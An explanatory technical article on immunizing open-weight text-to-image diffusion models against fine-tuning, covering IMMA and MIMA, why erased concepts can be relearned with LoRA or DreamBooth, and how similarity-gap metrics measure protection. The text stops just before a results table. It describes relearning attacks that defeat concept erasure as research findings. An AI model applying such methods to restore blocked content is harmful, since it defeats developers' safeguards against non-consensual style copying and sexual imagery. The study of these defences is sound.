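# Immunizing image generators against several concepts: does the protection reach unlisted members of the category?

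## What is immunization, and what would it mean to cover a category?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description. Developers of some generators, such as Stable Diffusion, publish the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the network behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and train it further. Training it on a few images, known as fine-tuning or adaptation, teaches it to depict something new, such as a pet, a class of objects or a painter's style. Anything a generator can learn to depict this way is called a *concept*. Most adaptation is harmless, but people also use it to copy artists without their consent or to make sexual images, and a developer who has released the weights can no longer stop them.

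Immunization is a change the developer makes to a generator's weights before release so that adapting it to chosen concepts fails or goes slowly, while the generator stays useful and teachable in other respects. Zheng and Yeh (2023) proposed it for text-to-image models in *IMMA* and studied one concept at a time. Zheng and Yeh (2024) extended it in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* with a method called MIMA, which they tested on groups of two or three concepts.

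A developer usually wants a safeguard to cover a whole *category* of related concepts rather than just two or three, but may have images of only some of its members. Suppose the category is Impressionism, represented by ten painters. The developer immunizes the model with pictures and names for seven of them: Monet, Renoir, Degas, Pissarro, Sisley, Morisot and Caillebotte. These are the *listed concepts*. Cassatt, Bazille and Guillaumin are *held-out members*, which belong to the category but which the developer did not use. Hokusai's woodblock prints are a *permitted concept*, because they fall outside the category and users should remain free to generate them and teach them to the model. The example is invented, but the problem is real, because someone who downloads the model may want images in Cassatt's style.

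### How a generator learns from noise and captions

Stable Diffusion and its relatives are diffusion models. Their training takes a picture with its caption and mixes random noise into the picture, sometimes a trace, sometimes so much that nothing of the original remains visible. The network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and estimates the noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook treatment, calls the network a "noise detective". Training compares the estimate with the true noise and adjusts the weights to shrink the error, over a very large number of pictures. In symbols, it minimizes

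$$L(x,c;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $x$ is the picture, $c$ the caption in numerical form and $\theta$ the weights. The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution, $x_t$ is the picture after mixing at noise level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. The factor $w_t$ lets some noise levels count for more than others, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of $t$ and $\epsilon$. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced the simplest form of this loss, with every $w_t$ equal to one.

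To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it. The original scheme takes about a thousand steps. The early steps settle the overall layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

The caption narrows down what may lie under the noise. A grey smear captioned "a haystack by Monet" is easier to clean up than the same smear without a caption, so a network that uses captions achieves a lower loss. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, which first compresses the picture into a smaller array called a latent and does all the noising and denoising there. The caption enters through cross-attention layers, where each location in the picture forms a "query" and each word of the caption supplies a "key" and a "value". Each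 location then receives a mixture of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key.

Some newer generators use flow matching instead. They predict a velocity, roughly the direction of travel between noise and picture, whereas a diffusion model predicts the noise itself (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*). Zheng and Yeh ran their relearning experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which predicts noise. Adaptation lowers the loss above on a handful of new images, and immunization aims to find starting weights that make this difficult.

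### Four ways to teach a concept

The common adaptation methods use essentially this same loss and differ in which numbers they allow to change.

Textual Inversion changes the fewest parameters. The generator's text encoder represents each word by a vector. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) add one made-up word and search for the vector that makes "a photo of" that word reproduce three to five example images. All the model's weights stay frozen, so the new word only gives users a way to prompt for images the generator could already produce.

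At the other extreme, *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) retrains all layers of the image network on three to five images, with captions that join a rare string of letters to an ordinary noun, as in "a [V] dog". The noun lets the network use what it already knows about dogs, but training may also make it draw every dog as this one. To counter this, the method mixes in pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model generated. Training takes about a thousand steps, or five minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

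LoRA, first developed for language models, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices (*LoRA*, 2021). For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 4, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

Custom Diffusion fine-tunes the part of the image network where text enters. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, fine-tuned the whole network and found that the weights in the cross-attention layers, only 5% of the parameters, changed far more than the rest. Within those layers, the caption feeds only into the matrices that compute keys and values. The method therefore trains just these matrices and the vector for a new word, so the user needs to store only about 3% of the model's weights. Here too, the training also needs images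 of other things. When Kumari and colleagues taught the model "moongate", a circular garden gate, using only images of moongates, it began to draw them for the prompt "photo of a moon". Adding 200 ordinary images with similar captions largely fixed this.

### Why erasure does not prevent relearning

Developers had several safeguards before immunization. The simplest are a licence that forbids misuse and a filter that checks prompts or finished pictures. A company can enforce both if it runs its generator on its own servers. Both are weak once the company publishes the weights, because users can ignore the licence and delete the filter, which is separate software.

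Artists can also protect their own pictures. Tools such as Glaze and Mist alter an image too slightly to notice, so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. The artist must treat each picture before publishing it, and untreated copies already in circulation remain unprotected. The protection can also be fragile. In a comparison by Zheng and Yeh, ordinary JPEG compression of the images defeated Mist, but a model that they had immunized with compressed images among the training material still resisted.

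In erasure, the developer retrains the model itself so that the name of a concept no longer produces the concept, commonly by teaching the network to respond to "Van Gogh" as it would to an empty caption. This works while the model is used as released, but further training can bring the concept back. Zheng and Yeh tested models that each had one of ten object classes erased. An image classifier recognized the erased class in 1.3% of the models' output on average, and in 45.5% after three passes of LoRA training over 20 images. The increase varied widely by class, from 2% to 91% for parachutes but only from 0.2% to 2% for cassette players. When they immunized the erased models before the same LoRA training, the average was 2.2%.

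Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) saw the same with styles in their paper on *GIFT*, a later immunization method. An erased model recovered Van Gogh's style within 100 training steps and could apply it to a cat, their test of whether the style carried over. They conclude that an attacker can fine-tune the erased model about as easily as the original. This is probably because erasure breaks the link between the name and the picture but leaves most of the model's ability to produce the picture intact. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reaches the same view after reviving erased concepts in models treated with two prominent erasure methods. If that ability remains, a few captioned images are enough to build a new link.

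The two goals are easy to compare in symbols. Write $c'$ for the unwanted concept, $\theta_{-c'}$ for the weights after erasure, and $\tilde{x}$ for a picture of the kind the original model would have produced for $c'$. Erasure aims at

$$p(\tilde{x}\mid c';\,\theta_{-c'})\approx 0,$$

which concerns the model as released. Immunization aims at

$$p(\tilde{x}\mid c';\,\mathcal{A}[\mathcal{I}(\theta_{-c'})])\approx 0,$$

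where $\mathcal{I}$ is the immunizing treatment and $\mathcal{A}$ is whatever adaptation the user performs afterwards. The second condition is much harder to meet, because the developer controls $\mathcal{I}$ and a stranger controls $\mathcal{A}$. It also shows that immunization need not replace erasure. For concepts the generator already knows, such as famous painters, the developer needs both: erasure so that the name alone does not work, and immunization so that the erasure lasts. For a private object that the generator has never seen, there is nothing to erase, and the developer can immunize the ordinary model.

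### Three things "covered" might mean

A developer who announces that a model is immunized against Impressionism could be making any of three claims.

The most modest claim is that the safeguard blocks every listed concept. To test it, one adapts the released model to Monet, then goes back to the released model and adapts it to Renoir, and so on through the seven painters. Each result has to be checked separately. If the protection fails only for Renoir, it does nothing to stop a user who wants Renoirs, yet the average over the seven will still look good.

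A stronger claim is that the safeguard blocks a listed concept even when the user brings different images of it or describes it in different words. The developer might have immunized against Monet with 20 pictures and the caption "an artwork of Claude Monet". The user may bring photographs of other canvases, captioned "hazy river at dawn, broken brushstrokes", without naming the painter. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the developer's image set as a finite sample of the underlying concept to protect against, and therefore vary the images and the captions separately. Zheng and Yeh had already used different images for immunization and for the simulated attack, but in the relearning experiments one generator produced both batches from the same kind of prompt, so the change was mild.

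For a category, the most important claim is that the safeguard blocks a held-out member. Suppose the user now brings paintings by Cassatt, whose name and pictures were not used in immunization. Success on the seven listed painters does not imply success on Cassatt. But failure on reworded captions for Monet would be a bad sign, because Cassatt differs from the listed material in both name and pictures.

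A fair test of a held-out member needs two further checks. First, a permitted concept, such as Hokusai's style, must remain as easy to teach as before. A model that can no longer learn anything would also fail to learn Cassatt, and that failure wouldn't show that the protection covers Impressionism. Second, the model must be tested before adaptation as well as after. If the developer erased only the seven listed painters, the generator may still produce a passable Cassatt on request, and making Cassatt hard to learn would then be of little use.

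### Measuring how much immunization achieves

Most experiments in this field report a *similarity gap ratio*, or SGR, which Zheng and Yeh introduced. One adapts two copies of the model to the same concept in the same way, one copy immunized and the other not, and measures how closely the output of each resembles reference images of the concept. With $s_0$ for the similarity without immunization and $s_1$ for the similarity with it,

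$$\mathrm{SGR}=100\times\frac{s_0-s_1}{s_0}.$$

If the ordinary copy reaches a similarity of 0.80 to real Monets and the immunized copy reaches 0.60, the SGR is 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 25%. An SGR of zero means immunization made no difference. A negative value means the immunized copy was closer to the references than the ordinary one, so immunization helped the attacker. When several concepts are listed, MIMA averages their SGRs. For example, six painters at 30% and one at zero give an average of almost 26%.

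The result depends on what "similarity" means, and experimenters generally use up to three measures:

- CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions. It turns each picture into a vector, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Because it learned from captions, it can give high scores to different things that people would describe in the same words.
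- DINO also yields vectors that one compares by cosine, but it learned from pictures alone, through training that rewards telling individual images apart. Ruiz and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Their example is two different yellow clocks, which CLIP may fail to separate.
- LPIPS is a distance. It compares two pictures through the internal responses of a vision network and approximates how different they look to a person. Since a larger distance means less resemblance, experimenters use one minus LPIPS.

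An SGR of 20% means that immunization lowered the average score by 20%, not that it blocked one attempt in five. Suppose five pictures would each have scored 0.80 without immunization. If all five now score 0.64, the SGR is 20%, but every one of them may still be a usable imitation. The SGR is also 20% if four still score 0.80 and the fifth scores zero.

A failed imitation also scores well above zero on CLIP. Ruiz and colleagues found that real photographs of the same subject score only 0.885 against each other. In a separate trial on five subjects, a good adaptation scored 0.853, while one they deliberately weakened by leaving out the class noun still scored 0.607. Those two scores give an SGR of 29%. On DINO, the same adaptations scored 0.744 and 0.303, which gives 59%. The trial did not involve immunization, and its subjects were objects and pets rather than painting styles, so these figures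 are only a rough guide. They do suggest that a CLIP-based SGR can be in the twenties even when a model has thoroughly failed to learn a subject, and that an SGR is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it is based on.

In IMMA's results for the French horn, the SGR was about 7% on one minus LPIPS, 8% on CLIP and 30% on DINO, while the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized a French horn fell from 80.2% to 0.4%. The garbage truck had similar ratios, about 7%, 5% and 20%, but the classifier still recognized it in 7.6% of the pictures, down from 40.8%. The similarity and recognition figures may come from different points in training, so the exact pairing is uncertain. Training length matters in any case, since MIMA's results for styles describe the models after 400 steps of LoRA and an attacker can keep training.

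Choosing a measure is even harder for a category of painters. A model that fails to learn Cassatt's style may produce a generic Impressionist picture instead, and CLIP could well rate that as close to a Cassatt, for the same reason that it confuses the clocks. The SGR would then be low even though the safeguard had worked. A convincing test on held-out painters would add a human or machine judge who can tell one Impressionist from another, and would report how many pictures that judge attributes to Cassatt.

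## How is a model immunized against one concept, and does that protect others?

A developer who wants to immunize an image generator against Van Gogh's style can simulate an attack before releasing the model. IMMA, which Zheng and Yeh published at a computer vision conference in 2024, does this by repeating two tasks in a loop. The inner task fine-tunes the model on the concept, as an attacker would. The outer task adjusts the weights the attacker would start from, so that the fine-tuned model still makes large errors on the concept. The idea comes from meta-learning, where researchers look for starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly, but IMMA looks for weights that make the network learn one particular task badly.

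### Training against a simulated attacker

Write $\phi$ for the numbers the attacker trains. With LoRA these are the thin matrices added to the model's own weights, with Textual Inversion the vector for a new word, and with DreamBooth the weights of the image network itself. Write $L_{\mathcal{A}}$ for the attacker's loss, which is essentially the noise-estimation error from the previous section. The objective is then

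$$\max_{\theta\in S}\; L_{\mathcal{A}}(x'_{\mathcal{I}},c';\,\theta,\phi^{\star})\quad\text{where}\quad \phi^{\star}=\arg\min_{\phi}\,L_{\mathcal{A}}(x'_{\mathcal{A}},c';\,\theta,\phi).$$

The right-hand side is the inner task, where the attacker takes the current weights $\theta$ and picks the $\phi$ that minimizes the error on pictures $x'_{\mathcal{A}}$ of the concept $c'$. On the left, the developer picks $\theta$ to make the error on other pictures of the same concept, $x'_{\mathcal{I}}$, as large as possible even after the attacker has done this. $S$ marks the weights the developer may change, which in practice are only the cross-attention layers.

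Solving the inner task properly would mean a complete fine-tuning run for every small change in $\theta$, which costs far too much. IMMA uses a single training step instead. For Van Gogh and LoRA, one pass of the loop goes like this:

1. The developer draws two batches of Van Gogh pictures, independently of each other.
2. The simulated attacker takes one training step on the first batch, adjusting the LoRA matrices so that the error falls.
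3. With those matrices in place, the developer measures the error on the second batch and moves the cross-attention weights in the direction that raises it.
4. The next pass begins with the new weights, and with the LoRA matrices as the attacker left them.

A thousand passes take about six minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. The developer then discards the LoRA matrices and releases the weights.

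The carry-over in the last step matters because an attacker that started afresh in every pass would never get beyond its first training step. The developer would then be immunizing the model only against the start of an attack. Zheng and Yeh tested this with photographs of a car and DreamBooth as the attack. Without the carry-over, DreamBooth learned the car.

Immunizing against DreamBooth also takes an extra step, because the attacker and developer change some of the same weights. After the attacker's update, the developer copies the altered weights into the model and makes the outer update from there, so the model repeatedly gets slightly better at generating the car and then slightly worse. Leaving out the copying also let DreamBooth learn the car.

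Raising the model's error on the concept without simulating an attacker is simpler, but it can also impair the model's ability to learn other concepts. Zheng and Yeh tried this on a wooden pot, then used DreamBooth to teach the model a purse, which it should still have been able to learn. The purse pictures came out badly. Zheng and Yeh do not analyse the cause, but a likely one is that the error has no upper limit and wrecking the whole network is an easy way to raise it. When DreamBooth is in the loop, every pass also includes a step that improves the model's pots, which probably undoes some of the damage.

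That restraint is a side effect, however, because the objective includes only $c'$. It has no term that keeps a purse teachable or makes a second pot hard to learn. Any effect on concepts the developer did not list, welcome or not, is called *spillover*.

### Two assumptions

IMMA assumes that the developer knows which adaptation method the attacker will use, and that there is one concept to block. The protection can work even when the first assumption is wrong. Zheng and Yeh immunized a model against DreamBooth and attacked it with Textual Inversion, then did the reverse, and the protection held both times. They show sample pictures but give no scores, so it is hard to know how much the protection weakened. Other changes by the attacker weaken it more. In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on five artists and measured an average SGR of 18% to 24% under the original conditions,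 and much less after they reworded the captions.

The objective assumes a single concept, and each immunized model in the main tests has only one listed concept.

### Relearning erased styles and objects

The main experiments date from 2023 and use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small generator by present standards. They start from models that had already lost one concept, either one of eight artists' styles or one of ten object classes, to a method called Erased Stable Diffusion. Zheng and Yeh immunized each model with 20 pictures of the erased concept, generated with Stable Diffusion before the erasure. They generated another 20 for the attacker, who ran LoRA over them 20 times.

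Immunization lowered the similarity scores for all eight artists on all three measures. Averaged over the artists, the published values give an SGR of about 24% on one minus LPIPS, 6% on CLIP and 24% on DINO (the averages quoted in the paper's text are slightly lower). The SGR varied widely between artists; on DINO, it was 40% for Thomas Kinkade and 15% for Kelly McKernan. Thirty people also compared pairs of pictures, one from the immunized model and one from the model without immunization. For every pair, all thirty chose the picture from the model without immunization as closer to the artist.

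The averages for the ten object classes were about 23%, 11% and 42%. The classifier results were even clearer, with immunization cutting recognition of the relearned object from 45.5% to 2.2%.

Zheng and Yeh also asked each model for the nine object classes they had not targeted. The classifier recognized these objects in 70.6% of the pictures on average before immunization, but in only 49.3% afterwards. They acknowledge this as a limitation and describe it as a trade of about 43 percentage points on the target for about 20 on the other classes.

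The damage to other classes varied widely, though. Immunizing against the garbage truck cut recognition of the other nine classes from 63.8% to 25.5%, while immunizing against the French horn cut it only from 64.9% to 57.6%. Yet the horn was better protected. After relearning, the classifier found it in 0.4% of pictures, compared with 7.6% for the truck. So strong protection does not necessarily require heavy damage to other classes. The published figures average over the nine other classes, so they do not show whether immunizing against the garbage truck reduced recognition of the gas pump, another machine, more than recognition of the tench, a fish.

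Zheng and Yeh also tested a broader concept, nudity. They took a model with nudity erased, immunized it with 50 explicit pictures and their prompts, and gave the attacker a different 50. They then ran 251 other prompts that had produced unsafe pictures in the original model and used an automatic detector to count exposed body parts. After LoRA, the count was 60% below the original model's without immunization and 80% below it with immunization, so immunization halved the count. Nudity is more like a category than a single painter's style is, and the test prompts were new to both sides. But the developer's and attacker's pictures were drawn at random from the same pool, so the test had no equivalent of a subtype that the developer had left out.

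### Personal items

The other main experiment used items the model had never seen. Zheng and Yeh took ten sets of photographs released by Kumari and colleagues, each with four to six pictures of one particular item, such as a castle, a chair or a purse. They immunized the ordinary model against one item at a time. The attacker then taught the model that item under a made-up word different from the one used in immunization, and asked for a picture of it on a beach.

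They also wanted to know whether the model could still learn the other nine items, and introduced a second ratio for this. Teach an item to the ordinary model and to the immunized one, and measure how similar the two models' pictures are to each other. Write $m_t$ for that similarity when the item is the target and $m_o$ when it is one of the others. The relative similarity gap ratio is

$$\mathrm{RSGR}=100\times\frac{m_o-m_t}{m_o}.$$

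It is near zero if immunization changes the results for other items as much as for the target, and it rises as the effect becomes more specific to the target. These are the averages over the ten items, in per cent:

| Attacker's method | SGR on CLIP | SGR on DINO | RSGR on CLIP | RSGR on DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 9.1 | 36.6 | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| DreamBooth | 2.3 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 28.3 |
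| DreamBooth with LoRA | 6.6 | 27.7 | 11.7 | 34.9 |

Protection was weakest against DreamBooth, which retrains the most weights, and strongest against Textual Inversion, which retrains none. The SGR under DreamBooth was negative for two items, the chair and a lighthouse. Zheng and Yeh inspected the images and found that DreamBooth had failed to learn either item even without immunization, so there was little for immunization to prevent.

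The RSGR was positive for every item and every method. This is evidence that, as the developer wanted here, protection did not spread evenly to whatever else a user might teach the model. Zheng and Yeh also conclude that immunization leaves the model's ability to learn other items unharmed, but the ratio cannot establish that. If the two models' pictures have a similarity of 0.90 for other items and 0.45 for the target, the RSGR is 50%. It is also 50% if the similarities are 0.60 and 0.30, in which case immunization has badly harmed the learning of other items too. Abdalla and colleagues later gave reason to doubt the conclusion when they found that IMMA degraded both the generation and the fine-tuning of unrelated, harmless concepts.

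### From Van Gogh to Monet

None of this tests a close relative of the target. The experiment that comes closest is in the MIMA paper, where Zheng and Yeh used it to explain why a multi-concept method was needed. They immunized a model against Van Gogh's style with IMMA, had an attacker relearn the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, and plotted the CLIP similarity to each painter during training. The similarity stayed low for Van Gogh, but they report no such protection for Monet and Picasso. A model they immunized against all three styles with MIMA resisted relearning all of them.

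Van Gogh learned a good deal from the Impressionists, and his broken brushwork and bright colour are closer to Monet's than to most other styles a generator can produce. If protection passed easily between related styles, it should have shown up in the Monet results. A developer who lists one painter should therefore not expect to cover others with similar styles.

The comparison is small, however. It tests only immunization against Van Gogh, and it relies on CLIP, the measure that showed the weakest effect of IMMA on styles, with an SGR for Van Gogh below 5% in the original experiments. Zheng and Yeh give curves for this comparison but no figures for the unlisted painters, so a slight effect on Monet could have gone unnoticed. Seven Impressionists also share features beyond their individual mannerisms, and a test with only Van Gogh listed cannot show whether immunizing against all seven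 would affect those shared features.

The failure to protect Monet also seems to conflict with the object experiments, where immunizing against one class made the model visibly worse at nine others. The difference is probably due in part to what the tests measured. The classifier scores measure how well the immunized model drew other objects when prompted, while the Monet curve measures how well it learned a style from examples. A model can lose much of its ability to draw something on request and still learn it from examples, which is why fine-tuning so easily undoes erasure. Damage to a neighbouring concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept is protected against fine-tuning.

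### One concept after another

A developer could run IMMA once for each concept on the list. In IMMA's appendix, Zheng and Yeh immunized one model against a castle, a chair and a guitar in turn. Afterwards, Textual Inversion could not learn any of the three. They took this as a sign that IMMA might extend to several concepts, but warned that similarity scores for other concepts may drop further than after a single run.

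Such damage is expected from the way IMMA works. Each run starts from the weights produced by the previous one, and its loss includes only one concept. When the developer immunizes against the guitar, nothing in the loss preserves the earlier protection against the chair or the model's ability to learn a bicycle. In the object experiments, one run reduced recognition of other classes from 70.6% to 49.3%, a loss of about three tenths. If each further run took the same share of what remained, recognition would fall to about 24% after three runs and 6% after seven, the number of listed painters in the Impressionist example. Nobody has measured this sequence, and the harm may build up more slowly if the effects of successive runs overlap. Even so, the method looks badly suited to long lists.

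If other concepts did suffer, the success with the castle, chair and guitar is harder to interpret. Whichever item came first had two more runs after it, with nothing to preserve its protection. That protection may have lasted, or the model may have become worse at learning personal items in general, which would have made all three look protected anyway. Using Textual Inversion as the attack adds to the doubt, because it can only find a word for something the generator can already draw, and a damaged generator can draw less. DreamBooth would have been a harder test because it can repair the weights as it trains.

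A category safeguard built this way would have the same ambiguity. Suppose a developer runs IMMA seven times, once for each listed Impressionist, and then finds that the model cannot learn Cassatt's style. This would show that the protection reached an unlisted Impressionist only if the same model could still learn the style of Hokusai, who was not an Impressionist.

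## How does multi-concept immunization work, and what did its experiments show?

A developer who runs IMMA once for each painter on a list has no way to preserve the protection against Monet while adding Renoir. MIMA, which Zheng and Yeh presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, covers the whole list in every pass of a single run. It simulates a separate attack for each listed concept, merges the attacked models into one, and adjusts the weights so that the merged model makes large errors on the listed concepts.

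In the same paper, Zheng and Yeh tried the sequential approach again, using IMMA to immunize a model against a car, then a castle, then a guitar. The treated model's images diverged from the untreated model's, both for the three targets and for other concepts. Zheng and Yeh concluded that the approach was not promising.

### One simulated attack per concept

Let $c_1,\dots,c_N$ be the captions of the $N$ listed concepts and $L$ the usual noise-estimation error. MIMA's objective is

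$$\max_{\theta\in S_u}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(x^{u}_{n},c_n;\,\mathrm{Merge}(\theta'_1,\dots,\theta'_N)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta'_n=\arg\min_{\theta\in S_l} L(x^{l}_{n},c_n;\theta).$$

On the right, attacker $n$ trains the model on pictures $x^l_n$ of concept $n$ and gets weights $\theta'_n$. On the left, the developer looks for starting weights $\theta$ that give the merged model a large total error on other pictures $x^u_n$ of the same concepts. $S_l$ and $S_u$ are the sets of weights that the attackers and the developer may change.

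As in IMMA, each simulated attack lasts a single training step. With Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso on the list, one pass goes like this:

1. The developer draws two batches of pictures for each painter.
2. Starting from the current weights, the developer makes three copies of the model and trains each for one step on the first batch of one painter.
3. The developer merges the three copies into a temporary model.
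4. The developer adds up the temporary model's errors on the second batches and calculates which change to the current weights would raise the total.
5. The developer makes a small change in that direction and discards the copies and the temporary model.

A pass with three concepts takes about 2.6 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Zheng and Yeh used 300 passes for erased styles and objects and 500 for personal items, or roughly 13 and 22 minutes. Each additional concept on the list adds a simulated attack to every pass.

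The calculation in the fourth step has to trace the effect of the starting weights through the attacks and the merge. With $\theta'$ for the merged weights, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta'}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\theta'_n}\,\frac{\partial\theta'_n}{\partial\theta}.$$

The last factor describes how the result of attack $n$ depends on the weights it started from. The middle factor describes how the merged model depends on that result, so Zheng and Yeh needed a differentiable merge.

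MIMA also simulates the attacker differently from IMMA. Its published algorithm omits the carry-over between passes that IMMA needed to stop DreamBooth, so each simulated attack starts from the current weights. But MIMA accounts for how changing those starting weights would change the attack, whereas Zheng and Yeh's published update rule for IMMA treats the attacker's parameters as fixed. Zheng and Yeh do not test whether this makes up for the missing carry-over. MIMA also uses the ordinary training loss for its attacks, so the developer does not have to choose a particular adaptation method to defend against.

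The objective adds up the errors without setting a minimum for each concept, so the sum can be large even if one concept contributes little. Since the noise-estimation error has no upper limit, making the model extremely bad at Monet could raise the total as much as making it moderately bad at all three painters.

### Merging the attacked models

MIMA merges most of the weights by averaging the copies. For the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, where the caption enters the image network, it uses a method from Kumari and colleagues. They devised it to combine separately trained models so that a user could put two new concepts, such as a pet dog and a moongate, into the same picture.

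Take one such matrix, and let $W^p$ be its original version and $W_n$ its version after the attack on concept $n$. Each word of a caption is a row vector, and multiplying it by the matrix gives a key or a value. Stack the word vectors of all the listed captions into a matrix $C$, and those of the regularization concepts, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, into $C_{reg}$. Finally, let $O$ contain the outputs $c_nW_n$ that each attacked copy gives for its own caption. The merged matrix $\varphi$ solves

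$$\min_{\varphi}\,\lVert C_{reg}\varphi-C_{reg}W^p\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad C\varphi=O.$$

The subscript $F$ means the norm squares every entry of the difference and adds them up. For Monet's caption, the merged matrix must produce exactly the same output as the copy trained on Monet, and likewise for the other painters. Among the matrices that meet this condition, the merge picks the one whose outputs on the regularization concepts are closest to the original outputs.

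The problem has an exact solution. Write $Q=C_{reg}^{\top}C_{reg}$ and introduce a matrix of Lagrange multipliers $M$ for the constraint:

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi,M)=\lVert C_{reg}\varphi-C_{reg}W^p\rVert_F^2-\mathrm{tr}\big((C\varphi-O)M^{\top}\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\varphi$ to zero gives

$$2Q\varphi-2QW^p-C^{\top}M=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varphi=W^p+\tfrac12\,Q^{-1}C^{\top}M.$$

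Substituting this into $C\varphi=O$ yields

$$CW^p+\tfrac12\,CQ^{-1}C^{\top}M=O,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M=2\,(CQ^{-1}C^{\top})^{-1}(O-CW^p),$$

and the merged matrix is therefore

$$\varphi^{\star}=W^p+Q^{-1}C^{\top}(CQ^{-1}C^{\top})^{-1}(O-CW^p).$$

The last bracket is the difference between the attacked copies' outputs and the original matrix's outputs for the listed captions. The factors before it convert that difference into a change to the matrix that disturbs the regularization concepts as little as possible.

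The formula for $M$ in the MIMA paper has $CQC^{\top}$ where this derivation has $CQ^{-1}C^{\top}$. The printed formula is wrong because it generally gives a matrix that violates the constraint. Kumari and colleagues' solution includes the inverse. Zheng and Yeh built MIMA on the public code for Custom Diffusion, so the missing inverse is more likely a misprint than an error in the experiments, though the paper doesn't show which it is.

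A small example makes the difference visible. Suppose that a word vector has only two numbers, each caption is one word, and the matrix produces one number per word. The original matrix is $W^p=(1,1)^{\top}$. There is one listed caption, $(1,1)$, and there are two regularization captions, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The original matrix gives $1+1=2$ for the listed caption, and the attacked copy gives 7, so the gap is 5. Then

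$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad CQ^{-1}C^{\top}=\tfrac14+1=\tfrac54,\qquad \varphi^{\star}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1/4\\1\end{pmatrix}\cdot\tfrac45\cdot5=\begin{pmatrix}2\\5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The merged matrix gives $2+5=7$ for the listed caption, as required. Its outputs for the regularization captions move from 2 to 4 and from 1 to 5, a total squared change of $4+16=20$. Splitting the correction evenly would also give 7, with a matrix of $(3.5,3.5)^{\top}$, but the squared change would be 31.25. The solution changes the first entry less than the second because the first regularization caption doubles any change to the first entry. With the printed formula, the factor $\tfrac45$ becomes $\tfrac15$, the matrix is $(1.25,2)^{\top}$, and the output for the listed caption is 3.25 instead of 7.

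If a second listed caption pointed in another direction, the two listed captions would determine both entries of this tiny matrix, and the regularization captions would make no difference. The regularization captions can have more effect with real word vectors, which have 768 numbers each in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The solution requires $Q$ to be invertible, which takes at least 768 independent regularization vectors. Kumari and colleagues used about a thousand randomly chosen captions. Zheng and Yeh describe far fewer: the single prompt "artwork" for styles, "object" for objects, and each item's category name, such as "cat" or "plant", for personal items. A caption in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has at most 77 word positions, so two or three captions cannot supply enough vectors. The program must either add captions or use some numerical workaround, but Zheng and Yeh don't say which.

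### Does the merge preserve other concepts?

The developer measures the merged model's error only on the listed captions, and the constraint already sets every key and value for those captions to what the attacked copies produce. So if the merge satisfies the constraint exactly, the choice of regularization concepts has no effect on the error or on the resulting change to the weights, a consequence that Zheng and Yeh do not discuss. The choice affects only how the merged model responds to other captions, and the developer discards that model at the end of each pass.

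The least-squares term may still matter in practice, for instance if the program solves the problem only approximately or leaves some of the captions' words out of $C$. The regularization pictures may also have an effect outside the merge. Zheng and Yeh generated 200 of them for the merge, but the merge formula uses only text. On their code's release page, they say the pictures are for "prior preservation", the usual name for DreamBooth's practice of mixing ordinary pictures into the training. If the simulated attacks include such pictures, they could influence the immunized weights in a way the formula doesn't capture. The paper has no experiment without any regularization, which would help show how much it contributes.

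By the same reasoning, the merged model differs from a set of separate attacks mainly in the averaged weights. When three copies are averaged, each painter's attack counts for only a third, and the training on Monet and Picasso also affects how the model handles Van Gogh. The constraint prevents this mixing in the keys and values for the listed captions.

### The experiments and the two baselines

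All the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the relearning tests, Zheng and Yeh again took eight artists' styles and ten object classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They formed five random pairs and five random trios of styles, and did the same with objects. They first erased each group's concepts with Unified Concept Editing, which can remove several at once. The immunization and the LoRA attack followed the same procedure as in the IMMA experiments, with separate sets of 20 generated pictures per concept.

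For the personal items, they used thirteen sets of photographs from Kumari and colleagues' collection, again grouped into five pairs and five trios. They attacked the same immunized weights with Textual Inversion, DreamBooth, DreamBooth with LoRA, and Custom Diffusion, and averaged the scores over the four methods.

The experiments compared MIMA with two ways of extending IMMA to several concepts. *Joint* pools the pictures of all the listed concepts and simulates a DreamBooth attack on the pool. *Compose* merges the key and value matrices as MIMA does, but freezes all the other weights during immunization. Comparing MIMA with Compose therefore indicates how much MIMA gains from also updating those other weights.

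The main score is the mean similarity gap ratio (MSGR), the average of the SGRs for the listed concepts. The table gives the average MSGR over the ten groups in each test, calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the lowest and highest MIMA scores. All values are in per cent.

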